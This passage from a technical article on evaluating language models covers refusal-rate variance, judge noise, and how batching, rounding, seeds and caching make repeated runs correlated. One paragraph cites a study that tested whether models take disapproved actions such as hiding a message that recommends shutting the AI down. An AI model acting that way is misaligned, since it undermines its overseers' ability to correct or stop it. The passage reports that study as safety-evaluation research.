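They also mistakenly treat the correlation as a measure of an agent's consistency. On the hardest level, they conclude that GPT-5 is far more consistent than GPT-4o because its correlation is twice as high. But their figures imply that W was about 0.09 for GPT-5 and 0.04 for GPT-4o, so GPT-5's results varied more from trial to trial. GPT-4o's results varied less because it failed almost everything, and its correlation was low because its success rates hardly differed between questions. W is therefore the better measure of consistency to report.

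For coding agents, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, ten times per configuration. They don't report B and W, but squaring the standard deviation of the solve rate between runs and multiplying by 500 gives a rough W. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks with one of the two agent programs tested, and its W is about 0.11 and its correlation about 0.5. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% with the other program, and its W is about 0.06 and its correlation about 0.74. Over five attempts, DeepSWE-preview got the same result every time on 63% of the tasks and Devstral-2 on 73%, compared with 80% for the coding problems above.

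Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent. The calculation includes only the noise between runs, so it supports claims about these 500 tasks, not about software repair in general.

In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, the scenario explained a median of only 8% of the variance. That figure counts only difficulty that all the models share, and scenarios that were hard for one model were often easy for another, so repeated runs of any one model can still be strongly correlated. B has to be estimated from the model under study, because a value from another model or an average of several could be badly wrong.

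### Refusals and other behaviors

Few studies directly measure B and W for safety behavior. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) comes closest. It tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, running each request five times at each of four temperatures. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 1.0, only 13% to 24% of requests, depending on the model, got more than one label over the five runs, so the requests were about as polarized as the coding problems, despite the higher temperature.

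Larsen's figures give a rough lower bound on the correlation for one model, Llama 3.1 8B. If every label change at temperature 1.0 was a switch between refusing and not refusing, W would be about 0.06. The model refused 79% of the time across all temperatures, which makes the total variance about 0.16 and the correlation about 0.6. Some changes were only between partial and full compliance, so the true correlation is probably higher. The value of 0.6 in the running example is realistic, though perhaps a little low for plainly harmful requests.

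Responses to borderline requests vary more from run to run. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and measured how often Llama 3.1 8B's responses matched the most common label for each request over all 20 runs. Agreement averaged 99% for requests about self-harm and 57% for requests involving copyrighted text. A team that picks borderline scenarios will have a larger W and will benefit more from repetition.

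W also includes inconsistency in the judge. In Larsen's experiment, when Qwen 2.5 7B gave five byte-identical responses to a request, the judge still gave them mixed labels in 9 of 154 cases, compared with 1 in 643 for Llama. Judges that give numerical scores can be much noisier. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judge models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times each, and 44.7% of the variance in scores came from the same judge giving different scores to the same answer.

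Asking the judge again reduces only this part of the noise, and the reduction is limited because repeated ratings are correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between repeated ratings of the same item, even after separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

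Likewise, if each scenario has only one wording, B includes any effect of that wording as well as differences between the situations themselves. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats wording as a separate source of variance, which researchers can reduce by averaging over several phrasings of each item. For a team with few scenarios, adding phrasings is more useful than running the same text a 26th time.

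The way researchers choose scenarios also affects what B means. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) built two candidate scenarios for each of 500 slots in *FIGS*, a benchmark of flattery and undue agreement in long conversations. If a reference model failed on exactly one of the two, they kept that one. B and any interval based on it then describe scenarios selected this way.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) faced a more severe version of the problem in *Propensity Inference*, which studied whether models take actions that people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommends shutting the AI down. Their first test environments typically produced no such actions, so they modified the environments until some appeared. To limit the resulting bias, they tried each modification on randomly chosen settings and models.

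The final study had more than 600,000 runs but only 11 environments, some of them variations on one situation. If B were 0.126, as in the running example, the average rate for new environments would have a standard error of at least √(0.126/11), or 10.7 percentage points, however many runs there were. Järviniemi and colleagues sensibly focus on how changes to an environment alter behavior, and their statistical model removes baseline differences from the comparison by giving each combination of language model and environment its own baseline rate. But when they pool environments, they assume that a given change has the same effect in all of them (on the scale of log odds), so the error bars don't include how much the effect might differ in a new environment.

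## How batching and rounding change a model's output

Those calculations assume that runs of the same scenario are independent. On a shared server this is only approximately true, because the scores a model computes for the next token depend slightly on how many other requests the server is handling. This can change a whole answer at temperature 0, but it hardly affects a behavior rate at ordinary temperatures unless the runs also share a random seed.

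### From a rounding error to a different answer

Language models compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The hardware rounds as it adds, so the order of the additions can change the total.

Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 10.0, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. If it adds from left to right, 10.0 + 0.04 is 10.04, which rounds to 10.0. The next two additions round the same way, so the total is 10.0. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 10.0 from the first pair and 0.08 from the second, and their sum of 10.08 rounds to 10.1. BF16, a common format for model weights, has similar precision. It keeps eight binary digits, equivalent to a little over two decimal digits, although the hardware usually keeps more while adding.

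The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. Servers group requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and process them together on a graphics processor (GPU), which is much faster than handling them one by one. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with four numbers, a to d, from one request. If the request is processed alone, the GPU splits the sum because parts of it would otherwise sit idle. One unit computes a + b, another computes c + d, and the GPU then adds the two results. In a batch of four, there is enough work for each unit to handle whole requests, so a single unit adds a, b, c and d in sequence.

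Suppose the four numbers from the rounding example add up to the score of a token that begins a refusal, and the token that begins a compliant answer scores exactly 10.0. At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score. When the request runs alone, the refusal token scores 10.1 and is picked. In a batch of four, the two tokens tie at 10.0. SGLang, a widely used inference engine (the software that runs the model), breaks ties by picking the token that comes first in the vocabulary (Gond, Kamath et al., *LLM-42*, 2026). If that is the compliant token, the model complies. The batch size depends on the server's load, which a researcher using a commercial endpoint can neither see nor control.

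Rounding error doesn't change most tokens, because the top-scoring token is far ahead of the runner-up. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, measured the gap between the top two scores when a small model solved 100 math problems in two number formats. Changing the format is a different source of rounding error from batching, but it disturbs the scores in a similar way. The outputs diverged on 59 problems. At the point of divergence, the median gap was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases it was exactly zero. On problems where the outputs agreed, the median gap was 5.9, which makes the top token about 365 times as likely as the runner-up.

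One flipped token can change everything after it, because the model chooses each token based on the text so far. Gond and colleagues ran requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time and then again under load. The two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first mismatch, the next matching stretch was close to zero tokens long for most requests.

### The older explanation

Many people blame this variation on parallel threads. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and if each adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes (an "atomic add"), the order of the additions depends on which threads finish first.

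Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) accepts that this can happen but rejects it as the explanation for varying output from language models. The forward pass, the computation that turns the text so far into scores for the next token, normally contains no atomic adds. Programmers can usually keep a GPU busy by giving each unit whole requests. When they must split one sum between units, they can combine the parts in a fixed order with little loss of speed. In the paper's test, multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same result to the last bit every time.

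On this account, the server is deterministic, in that identical sets of requests would produce identical answers. It looks random to each customer because the answer depends on the batch size, which depends on other customers' requests. The software lacks batch invariance, the property that a request's numerical result does not depend on which other requests are processed with it.

Later tests support He. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) repeated computations with the same hardware type, software, number format and batch size, and got bit-identical results even on different physical cards. The exceptions were some models compressed to integers. Cankaya traced their differences to one kernel (a small GPU program that performs a single operation) that did use atomic adds, so the thread explanation is right for a few setups.

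Cankaya also found that replacing the text of neighboring requests never changed the result as long as the batch kept its shape. This is reassuring for the independence assumption because it means other customers' requests can affect a run only through their presence in the batch, not through their content.

### How often answers change, and what it costs to prevent it

He asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout.

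The difference at the 103rd token among the eighty texts would not affect anything that most studies score. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in both wording and final answers by giving two models 1,319 math problems at temperature 0 under three loads (8 problems at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once). For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed with the load on 790 problems (60%), and the final answer changed on 33 (2.5%). For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 484 and 16. Each model's overall accuracy varied by no more than 0.3 points, because the changes mostly canceled out. Refusals might change more easily than math answers if a single early token decides them, but that token would still need to be nearly tied with another.

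SGLang has a deterministic mode that builds on He's kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports tests of this mode and the normal mode on Qwen3-8B, with 50 trials per test. In normal mode, one prompt sent in batches of different sizes produced three or four distinct outputs, and prompts cut from one long text at different lengths and batched at random produced up to 18 distinct outputs. In deterministic mode, every test produced only one distinct output.

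Deterministic inference is slower because it fixes the order of addition, and no single order is efficient on both a nearly idle server and a full one. In He's timing test, 1,000 short answers from an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds normally, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after tuning. LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34%. The slowdown can be much larger on a busy server. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second when one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a deterministic answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. Zhao and colleagues measured performance losses of up to 74% in vLLM, another popular engine.

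These slowdowns are now shrinking quickly. Detent keeps the fast kernels but fixes in advance the few values that the engine would otherwise read from the batch when selecting a kernel. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a normal server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the engines' own deterministic modes. DeepSeek wrote batch-invariant kernels for its latest large model from the start, and the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes the overhead as negligible when the model is generating text. Researchers may therefore encounter deterministic endpoints more often, and they need to know how such endpoints affect repeated runs.

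### How far token probabilities move

At temperatures above 0, the effect of batching depends on how much it shifts the probabilities from which the sampler draws. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured this shift directly in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They placed test questions in batches of 2 to 16 with randomly chosen neighbors and repeated each setup 50 times. At every step they recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens. They stopped where any of the 50 texts diverged, so that they always compared predictions from the same preceding text. They used four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of processor.

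About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points between the lowest and highest of the 50 runs. Roughly 1% varied by as much as 5 points. Only probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably. This pattern was much the same for every model and processor, and for versions of one model from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger batches produced somewhat more variation.

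The reason lies in how scores become probabilities. If rounding raises a token's score by a small amount δ relative to its rivals, its probability p changes by approximately

p(1 − p)δ.

With δ = 0.04, a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.51, but a probability of 0.01 rises only to 0.0104. Fu and colleagues confirmed that the scores themselves varied by similar amounts at every level of probability. Most steps in a text have one obvious next token, so rounding has little effect on them. It matters at the few steps where more than one token is likely, which may include the choice of whether to refuse a borderline request.

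### Mixture-of-experts models

Rounding errors can also change which parts of a model process a token. Many current models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router that scores them and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are almost tied for the last of those spots, a rounding error can swap them and change the layer's output by much more than the error itself.

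Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured such swaps in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They generated answers to 2,048 math problems with one engine, then ran the same texts through a training engine. About 10% of the routers' choices differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common as in a dense model, which has no experts. Two engines differ in more ways than two batches on one server do, so batching alone probably causes fewer swaps.

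The experts' outputs also have to be added together, and *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence* (Zhu, 2026) isolates the effect of the order in which they are added. DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses six routed experts per token, which allows 720 orders. Zhu tried all of them at a single layer and changed nothing else. Depending on the rounding rule, one short prompt got 10 or 11 different continuations. Zhu also tested a Chinese prompt meaning "A friend called yesterday", under a rule where swapping the first two experts makes no difference, which leaves 360 distinct orders. Of these, 202 led to a story in which the call was about layoffs and 113 to one in which it was about hiring. Rounding can therefore change the meaning of an answer, but the experiment doesn't show how often that happens, since a real server may never use most of those orders.

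It's less clear that mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to batch size than dense ones. In the *Detent* experiment, the load changed 790 texts from the mixture-of-experts model and 484 from the dense model, but the models also differed in size and family. When Xin and colleagues checked the probabilities of the first 16 tokens in 26 test situations, they found changes in 9 situations for the dense model and 5 for the mixture-of-experts model. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one prompt in several kinds of batch and counted distinct completions. A first sweep gave 2 for a dense model and 4 for a mixture-of-experts model. Five repeats of the sweep gave 1 and 2 for the same models, while a second dense model gave 2 and a second mixture-of-experts model averaged 3.8. Mixture-of-experts models may plausibly be more sensitive, but counts from a single prompt are too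 unstable to support much.

### Repeats at temperature 0

At temperature 0 the sampler makes no random draw, so two runs of a prompt can differ only if the server state differs. The share of refusals among repeated runs then shows how often the server was in a state that led to a refusal, not the probability that the model assigns to refusing.

The Feynman test shows how much the split between two answers at temperature 0 can differ from the split at temperature 1. Rounding could change the choice between "Queens" and "New York City" only if the two had almost equal scores, so at temperature 1 the model would have picked them about equally often, but at temperature 0 the split was 992 to 8.

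On a batch-invariant endpoint, the way the server batches requests can't change the output, so repeated runs add no information. In the running example, all 25 runs of a scenario would produce the same text. The variance within scenarios (W) would be zero and the design effect would be 25, so the 1,000 runs per condition would count as 40 observations. The team could have learned as much from one run per scenario and used the other 960 runs on new scenarios.

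An ordinary endpoint is only slightly better. The texts may all differ, but if load changes the scored outcome as rarely as it did in the math experiment, the 25 outcomes will be the same on nearly every scenario.

None of this applies to models that ignore the temperature setting, because repeated runs on them are actual samples from their output distributions. DeepSeek's reasoning model is one example, according to the documentation Akimitsu quotes.

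### Repeats at temperature 1

When a model samples its output at random, runs that share a server state are correlated. The correlation equals the variance of the refusal probability across states divided by the total variance. Suppose the refusal probability averages 0.5, and the batch is equally likely to raise or lower it by 0.01. The variance across states is 0.01², or 0.0001, and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so the correlation is 0.0004.

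If all 25 runs of a scenario share the same shift, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.0004, or about 1.01, which is too small to notice. If all 1,000 runs of a condition shared it, the design effect would be 1.40, and the standard error from the formula for independent runs would be about 15% too small. The variance would double at about 2,500 runs with the same shift.

The largest shifts that Fu and colleagues commonly saw have little effect on this. Values within a range of 5 percentage points have a variance of at most 0.025², so the correlation at a probability of 0.5 is at most 0.0025. With 25 runs, the design effect is at most 1.06.

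Batching is also unlikely to push 1,000 runs in the same direction. The size and sign of a rounding error depend on the prompt and the position in the text, so a batch size that favors refusal in one scenario may well favor compliance in the next. The batch also changes during a single answer as other requests arrive and finish. Fu and colleagues conclude that server noise can substantially affect text at temperatures above 0. That may be true of the exact wording, but the sampler's own randomness has a far larger effect on a behavior rate. A shift large enough to matter across a whole condition would need another cause, such as a different number format or engine behind the same endpoint.

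### Reused random seeds

Sampling software gets its random numbers from a generator, and a starting number called the seed determines the whole sequence. On an ordinary server, fixing the seed doesn't guarantee the same answer, because the probabilities still vary with the batch. Deterministic servers remove that variation. SGLang computes random noise from the seed, adds it to the token scores and picks the highest total, so the same input and seed always give the same token at any temperature. Xin and colleagues generated 512 answers on their system at temperature 1 with fixed seeds, then replayed them in different batches. Every answer matched bit for bit.

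This helps when checking a result, but it defeats the purpose of repeated runs if an experiment uses one seed throughout. Gond and colleagues remark that many developers set the seed to 42 out of habit. If the team in the example does so on a deterministic endpoint, it gets 25 copies of one answer per scenario, just as at temperature 0, except that each answer is now a single random draw. For a claim about these 40 scenarios, the standard error is 4.6 points, the same as with one run per scenario, instead of the 0.9 points that 25 separate draws would have given. The error could be larger still if the software also reuses the same random numbers across scenarios, since one unusual draw could then push many scenarios the same way.

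Counting distinct texts would expose these copies, although a model with a strong preference can also write the same short refusal many times even when the setup is sound. The problem is harder to spot on an ordinary endpoint that accepts seeds. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and starts a refusal if the number is below the refusal probability. If that probability varies between 0.29 and 0.31 depending on the batch, runs that reuse the same draw can disagree only when it falls between those two values, which has a 2% chance. A later draw that falls close to a threshold between two tokens can still change the wording, so the team may see 25 different texts that all contain the same decision.

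The team can fix this by giving each of the 25 runs of a scenario its own seed and recording it. They can use the same list of seeds for both system prompts, which may make the comparison more precise.

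## How caching links one run to another

Like a reused seed, caching (storing earlier work to save time or money) can turn 25 runs into copies of one answer, and it can do so at any temperature. Response caching stores a finished answer and returns it when the same prompt recurs, so the model never performs a new run. This can ruin a repeated-run experiment. Prefix caching stores only the server's intermediate results for the opening part of a prompt, and the model still generates a new answer. Its effect on a behavior rate is much smaller, but it is on by default in many systems and may affect one condition more than the other.

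### Stored answers

A response cache can sit in the researcher's own software or at a gateway between the researcher and the provider. In the typical design, which the popular programming framework LangChain uses, the software keeps one response for each prompt and returns it whenever that prompt comes up again (Dai, Jia and colleagues, 2025, *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows*).

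In the running example, the first run of each scenario would be a real draw from the model and the other 24 would be copies, as with a reused seed on a deterministic endpoint. The team would have 40 observations per condition instead of 1,000. The estimated variance between runs would be zero, so an interval for these 40 scenarios would have no width. An interval for new scenarios would still be about right if the team calculated it from the 40 scenario rates, because that method does not count the copies as separate observations.

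If the team reran the script a week later to check the result, the cache would return the same 2,000 outcomes and the replication would look perfect.

Some caches also match prompts by meaning. Dai and colleagues mention two, GPTCache and MeanCache, that reuse an earlier answer when a new prompt is similar to the old one. If system prompts A and B differ by a single sentence, such a cache could return A's answers to B's requests and hide a real difference between the prompts' effects.

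Storing answers is still useful because it makes an experiment free to rerun and easy for others to check. Dai and colleagues' solution, Mnimi, keeps a list of separately drawn answers for each prompt. The programmer declares how each part of the program may use the list. A call marked "Repeatable" starts from the top of the list every time. A call marked "Independent" continues from where the previous call stopped and requests a new answer from the model when the list runs out.

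They illustrate this with a game in which the model guesses three numbers for a player: one from 1 to 1,000, then one from 1,001 to 2,000, then another from 1 to 1,000. Alice plays two games, so she guesses from the lower range four times. The stored answers for that prompt are 2, 68, 109 and 12. If every call is Repeatable, she guesses 2 all four times. If every call is Independent, she guesses 2 and 68 in the first game and 109 and 12 in the second. The programmer can also combine the two types so that Alice repeats her guess within a game but gets a new one for the next game. She then guesses 2 twice in the first game and 68 twice in the second.

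The 25 runs of a scenario should be Independent calls, so that running the script again replays the same 25 draws at no cost. In a test on a tool that repairs ambiguous programming problems, the original run cost $1.10 and the replay cost nothing. Doubling the number of programs the tool sampled cost $0.84 with the stored answers and $1.68 without them. A simple experiment can instead include the run number in the key used to store each answer. Neither method makes the original draws independent. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their independence still depends on the provider.

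### How a stored prefix changes the arithmetic

When a model processes a prompt, it calculates numbers called keys and values for every token at every layer, and uses them to process later tokens. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts start with the same 2,000 tokens, the server can therefore save those tokens' keys and values from the first request and reuse them for the second.

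With exact arithmetic, this would never change an answer. Rounding makes a difference. Suppose a prompt has 2,050 tokens and the server has stored results for the first 2,000:

1. Without the stored prefix, the server processes all 2,050 tokens together. With it, the server processes only the last 50.
2. The GPU therefore adds the same numbers in a different order and rounds them differently, as it does when the batch size changes.
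3. The stored values may also differ slightly from recomputed ones. In a conversation, the server calculated the values for the model's own earlier words one token at a time while generating them. If it had to recompute them, it would process them all at once.
4. As with batching, the small shift in token scores can flip a near-tie and change the rest of the text.

Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, tested whether the stored values cause the difference. A 14-billion-parameter model answered 200 science questions at temperature 0. Lorup had it continue each partly written answer both from the keys and values it had stored while writing and from those recomputed from the same tokens. Repeats of either method matched exactly, but the two methods gave different continuations on 166 of the 200 questions. Lorup then swapped the stored values between the two methods.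 In two sets of questions, all 67 continuations that had differed now followed the swapped-in values. With 32-bit arithmetic, which has much smaller rounding errors, the two methods always produced the same text.

### Eighty agent episodes with reuse on and off

*Same Request, Different Answer* (Patodiya, 2026) measured how often prefix caching changes the output of agents. The study used 80 episodes from a tool-use benchmark in which a model operates simulated services over several turns. Each episode takes about ten requests, and each request resends the whole conversation so far, the kind of work prefix caching speeds up most. Patodiya set the temperature to 0, fixed the seed and sent one request at a time, so neither sampling nor batching could cause differences.

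The experiment covered ten configurations of three models, two inference engines (llama.cpp and vLLM) and four main weight formats. The formats store each weight in anywhere from 16 bits down to about three. Using fewer bits, called quantization, lets a model fit on a smaller machine.

Patodiya ran each configuration twice with prefix reuse off, and the second run matched the first in every token and every reported probability. With reuse on, the agent's output differed from the uncached output by at least one token in 36% to 91% of episodes, depending on the configuration.

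Patodiya then studied one model, Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp, in more detail. For each format, he ran the episodes in ten random orders. The table compares those results with a simpler test on 200 math problems, each answered in a single request. The last column gives the median amount by which caching changed the gap between the two highest token scores.

| Weights | Agent episodes that differed | Math answers that differed | Change in score gap |
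|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 37.4% | 3.5% | 0.028 |
| 8-bit | 59.5% | 44.5% | 0.10 |
| 4-bit | 82.5% | 41.5% | 0.16 |
| 3-bit | 77.1% | 48.0% | 0.14 |

The increase from 16-bit to 4-bit is 45 points, with a 95% interval of 35 to 56. All ten orders used the same 80 episodes, and Patodiya rightly accounts for this by resampling episodes and orders separately to compute the interval.

Quantization made near-ties between tokens only about 1.2 times as common. It had a larger effect on the size of the disturbance, as the last column shows. To find out why, Patodiya converted the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit format, which barely changes their values but makes the engine use its 16-bit arithmetic. The share of episodes that differed fell from 82% to 33%. Most of the increase therefore comes from how llama.cpp computes with quantized weights, and another engine might behave differently.

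At 16 bits, single answers rarely changed, but more than a third of the episodes changed. One changed token in a tool call can alter the result the tool returns, and every later request contains that result.

### State left by earlier requests

The output depended on what the server had processed before, which is the more troubling finding for the independence assumption. Patodiya ran the whole workload twice on one llama.cpp server with the 4-bit model and prefix reuse on. The second run differed from the first in 31 of 80 episodes. Most of these differences came from a second cache, which llama.cpp has had on by default since October 2025. It stores whole conversations and looks for the one whose opening best matches the new request. With that cache off, only 1 of 80 episodes differed. It was the first episode, which had started with an empty cache in the first run.

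Request order also mattered. Running an uncached pass between the two cached ones raised the number of differing episodes from 31 to 62. When the two cached passes ran back to back under five random episode orders, between 20% and 29% of episodes differed.

The vLLM results support the same conclusion. When each run had a newly started server, all 80 episodes matched between the two runs. When the runs shared a server, 7 episodes differed in one session and 22 in another.

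This variation was deterministic. When Patodiya overwrote the cache with the same text before every episode, all 205,472 tokens compared were identical across three episode orders. The cached output still differed from the uncached output in 40% to 80% of episodes, depending on the format. A cached server can produce the same output every time it starts from the same state, but that state isn't part of the request, and researchers seldom record it.

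These were open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, run on a single consumer graphics card. Patodiya doesn't claim that the percentages apply to large commercial services, where many customers' requests share limited cache space.

### Changed texts and changed averages

Caching can change the text a model writes without changing its answer. Verma compared caching on and off for three models on 1,000 math problems, in five sets of 200. Between 34% and 47% of the texts differed, depending on the model, but mean accuracy changed by −0.1, 0.9 and 0.0 points. About 1% to 2% of answers went from right to wrong, and a similar or slightly larger share went from wrong to right.

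Patodiya found the same pattern in 1,300 answers to math problems. Twenty changed between right and wrong, and 13 of those were right only with caching. Accuracy was 0.5 percentage points higher with caching, with a 95% interval of −0.2 to 1.2. In Lorup's experiment, 20 of 200 answers changed between right and wrong, but accuracy differed by only one percentage point.

Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) disagree in *The Illusion of Equivalence*. They tested three models with three ways of choosing tokens, and accuracy was higher with caching in eight of the nine combinations. They conclude that the difference is systematic. But the combinations share models and math problems, so the nine results are not independent. The comparison was also unusual because the uncached version recomputed the entire text for every new token, which ordinary servers don't do.

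Another problem is that they limited answers to 128 tokens. When Verma applied that limit to Qwen3-8B on the same benchmark, it cut off 99% of the answers. Their models may write shorter solutions, but if many answers were cut off, accuracy would partly measure how early in an answer the model gave its result. The evidence that caching leaves average accuracy nearly unchanged is stronger, at least for math problems. None of these four studies measured refusals.

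At temperature 1, caching probably has only a small effect on a refusal rate. If the gap between two scores changes by 0.16, the median for 4-bit weights, a token's probability of 0.5 changes by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.16, or 4 percentage points. If the choice between refusing and complying depended on that token in all 40 scenarios, and the shifts went in random directions, the average rate would typically move by 4/√40, or about 0.6 percentage points. With 16-bit weights, it would move by about 0.1 percentage points. Running the same scenario more times wouldn't average out the shift if every run used the same stored prefix.

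### Cached requests on a commercial service

Outside researchers can rarely see whether caching changes the numbers inside a commercial model. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) found evidence of such a change in an OpenAI embedding service, which converts a text into a list of numbers without random sampling. They sent the same 5,000-token prompt 25 times in a row. In one such series, 15 responses contained identical numbers and took around 0.1 seconds. Six responses took less than 0.04 seconds, which indicates that the server had reused stored results, and these six contained a slightly different set of numbers. The first number, for instance, was 0.005358 instead of 0.005349. The other four responses differed from both groups, perhaps because they came from other types of GPU.

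The differences were tiny, and Gu and colleagues can only guess that they arise because the service stores the reused values at lower precision. Still, the series shows that consecutive, identical requests to a commercial endpoint can include both cached and uncached runs.

Gu and colleagues also found that seven of the 17 providers they audited in late 2024 shared caches between customers, so another customer's request could determine whether a researcher's run was cached. At least five providers changed their systems or documentation after the team reported the results. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* now rules out sharing caches between organizations.

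### When one condition runs warm and the other cold

A cache is warm for a request if it already holds a matching prefix, and cold if it doesn't. When the cache is warm for one condition and cold for the other, small effects on each run matter more because they become part of the difference between conditions.

If conditions have prompts of different lengths, caching may be available in only some of them. By default, OpenAI caches prompts of at least 1,024 tokens on GPT-5.6 and later models. Suppose a scenario takes 700 tokens, system prompt A takes 200 and system prompt B takes 400. The combined prompts then have 900 and 1,100 tokens, so the server can reuse prefixes only under B. The comparison would mix the effect of the system prompt with any effect of caching. Alternating between conditions would not separate the two, because the combined prompt under A is always too short to be cached.

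Run order can also matter. If both conditions begin with the same long document or list of tools, the condition that runs first can leave that material in the cache for the other. Patodiya warns that comparisons made at different times on a shared endpoint are confounded by whatever the endpoint processed in between.

Timing also affects whether a run uses the cache. Anthropic's cache entries last five minutes by default, renewed with each use, and become available only once the first response has started. If a team sends 25 identical requests simultaneously, they will all miss the cache, but most can hit it if the team sends them one after another. OpenAI keeps cached results on individual machines and may send requests to other machines when traffic exceeds 15 requests per minute, so a condition with a higher request rate may use the cache less.

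Many experiments use prompts shorter than the minimum length for caching, so these concerns don't apply to them, but they usually do apply to agent experiments. In the coding sessions that *TraceLab* (2026) analyzed, about 96% of prompt tokens came from the cache, and a ten-minute pause by the user was enough to cause a miss. Anthropic's service caches only when a request enables caching, but agent software may enable it without the researcher's knowledge. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, manages caching automatically, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*.

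When an experiment compares different models, their cache use may differ for reasons unrelated to the experiment. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that requests to a production service tended to reuse either most of their prompt or none of it, and that models with similar traffic had very different hit rates.

### Detecting a cache

Exact duplicates are the best sign of response caching. Suppose a model writes 200-token answers at temperature 1, and the tokens it samples have an average probability of about 0.9. The chance that a second run reproduces the first is roughly 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion, so even one pair of identical long answers is suspicious. For a 10-token refusal the chance is about 35%, so duplicates are weak evidence of caching. The provider's usage record is a second check, because answers from a cache on the researcher's own computer use no tokens. If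 the experiment has 2,000 outcomes but the provider charged for 80 requests, the other 1,920 are copies.

Prefix caching can sometimes be detected from response times, but not from duplicate answers, because the model still generates every answer anew. In their audit, Gu and colleagues measured the time to the first token for 250 requests designed to hit the cache and 250 with new random text, in random order, and tested whether the first group was faster. They detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers. The test worked best with prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more and could not reliably classify single requests. It also missed DeepSeek's cache, even though DeepSeek's token counts confirmed that the requests were hitting it, so the lack of a speedup doesn't prove that caching is off.

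Reported token counts are easier to use. Each OpenAI response includes a `cached_tokens` field, and Anthropic's equivalent is `cache_read_input_tokens`. According to xAI's *Prompt Caching*, a count of zero means that the server computed the whole prompt from scratch. A missing count doesn't rule out caching, since the version of vLLM that Patodiya used left the field empty while its log showed hit rates of 87% to 99%. Reported counts also may not match the computation, since OpenAI notes that eligibility for the cached price doesn't guarantee that a request reuses stored results.

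### Turning caching off or resetting it

Researchers who run their own server can turn prefix reuse off, which removed all the differences between repeated runs in Patodiya's tests but tripled the average time per request, from 0.29 to 0.87 seconds. Turning off only llama.cpp's second cache added 5% to that time, and restarting the server between runs took about two seconds. With these faster measures, repeating the same requests in the same order gives nearly or exactly the same results, but each episode is still not independent of the ones before it. With the second cache off, 12 to 20 of the 80 episodes still differed from the uncached output under some orders and matched it under others. Researchers should also check that a reset has worked, because llama.cpp's command for erasing the cache reported success but left the stored results in place.

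Researchers can't erase the server's cache on a commercial endpoint, but they can often avoid using it. With Anthropic, they leave out the field that requests caching. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and later models, they select the explicit caching mode and mark no part of the prompt for storage. Giving each condition its own `prompt_cache_key` keeps OpenAI from reusing cached prefixes across conditions, although it can still reuse them within each condition.

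Avoiding the cache costs little for short prompts but a lot for agents. If 96% of an agent's input comes from the cache at a tenth of the normal price, and OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal price to store the rest, turning caching off makes the input about seven times as expensive. It also makes the experiment less like ordinary use. For a claim about ordinary use, the team would do better to leave caching on, send one unscored request for each prompt to warm the cache, and check that the share of cached tokens is similar in both conditions.

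## Different systems behind one model name

Batching and caching mostly change individual answers and have little effect on averages, but a different inference engine or an update to the service behind a model's name can shift the average. The same name can refer to systems with different engines, default settings, hidden instructions or filters, because these can differ between hosts and a provider can change them at any time.

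### The same weights on different engines

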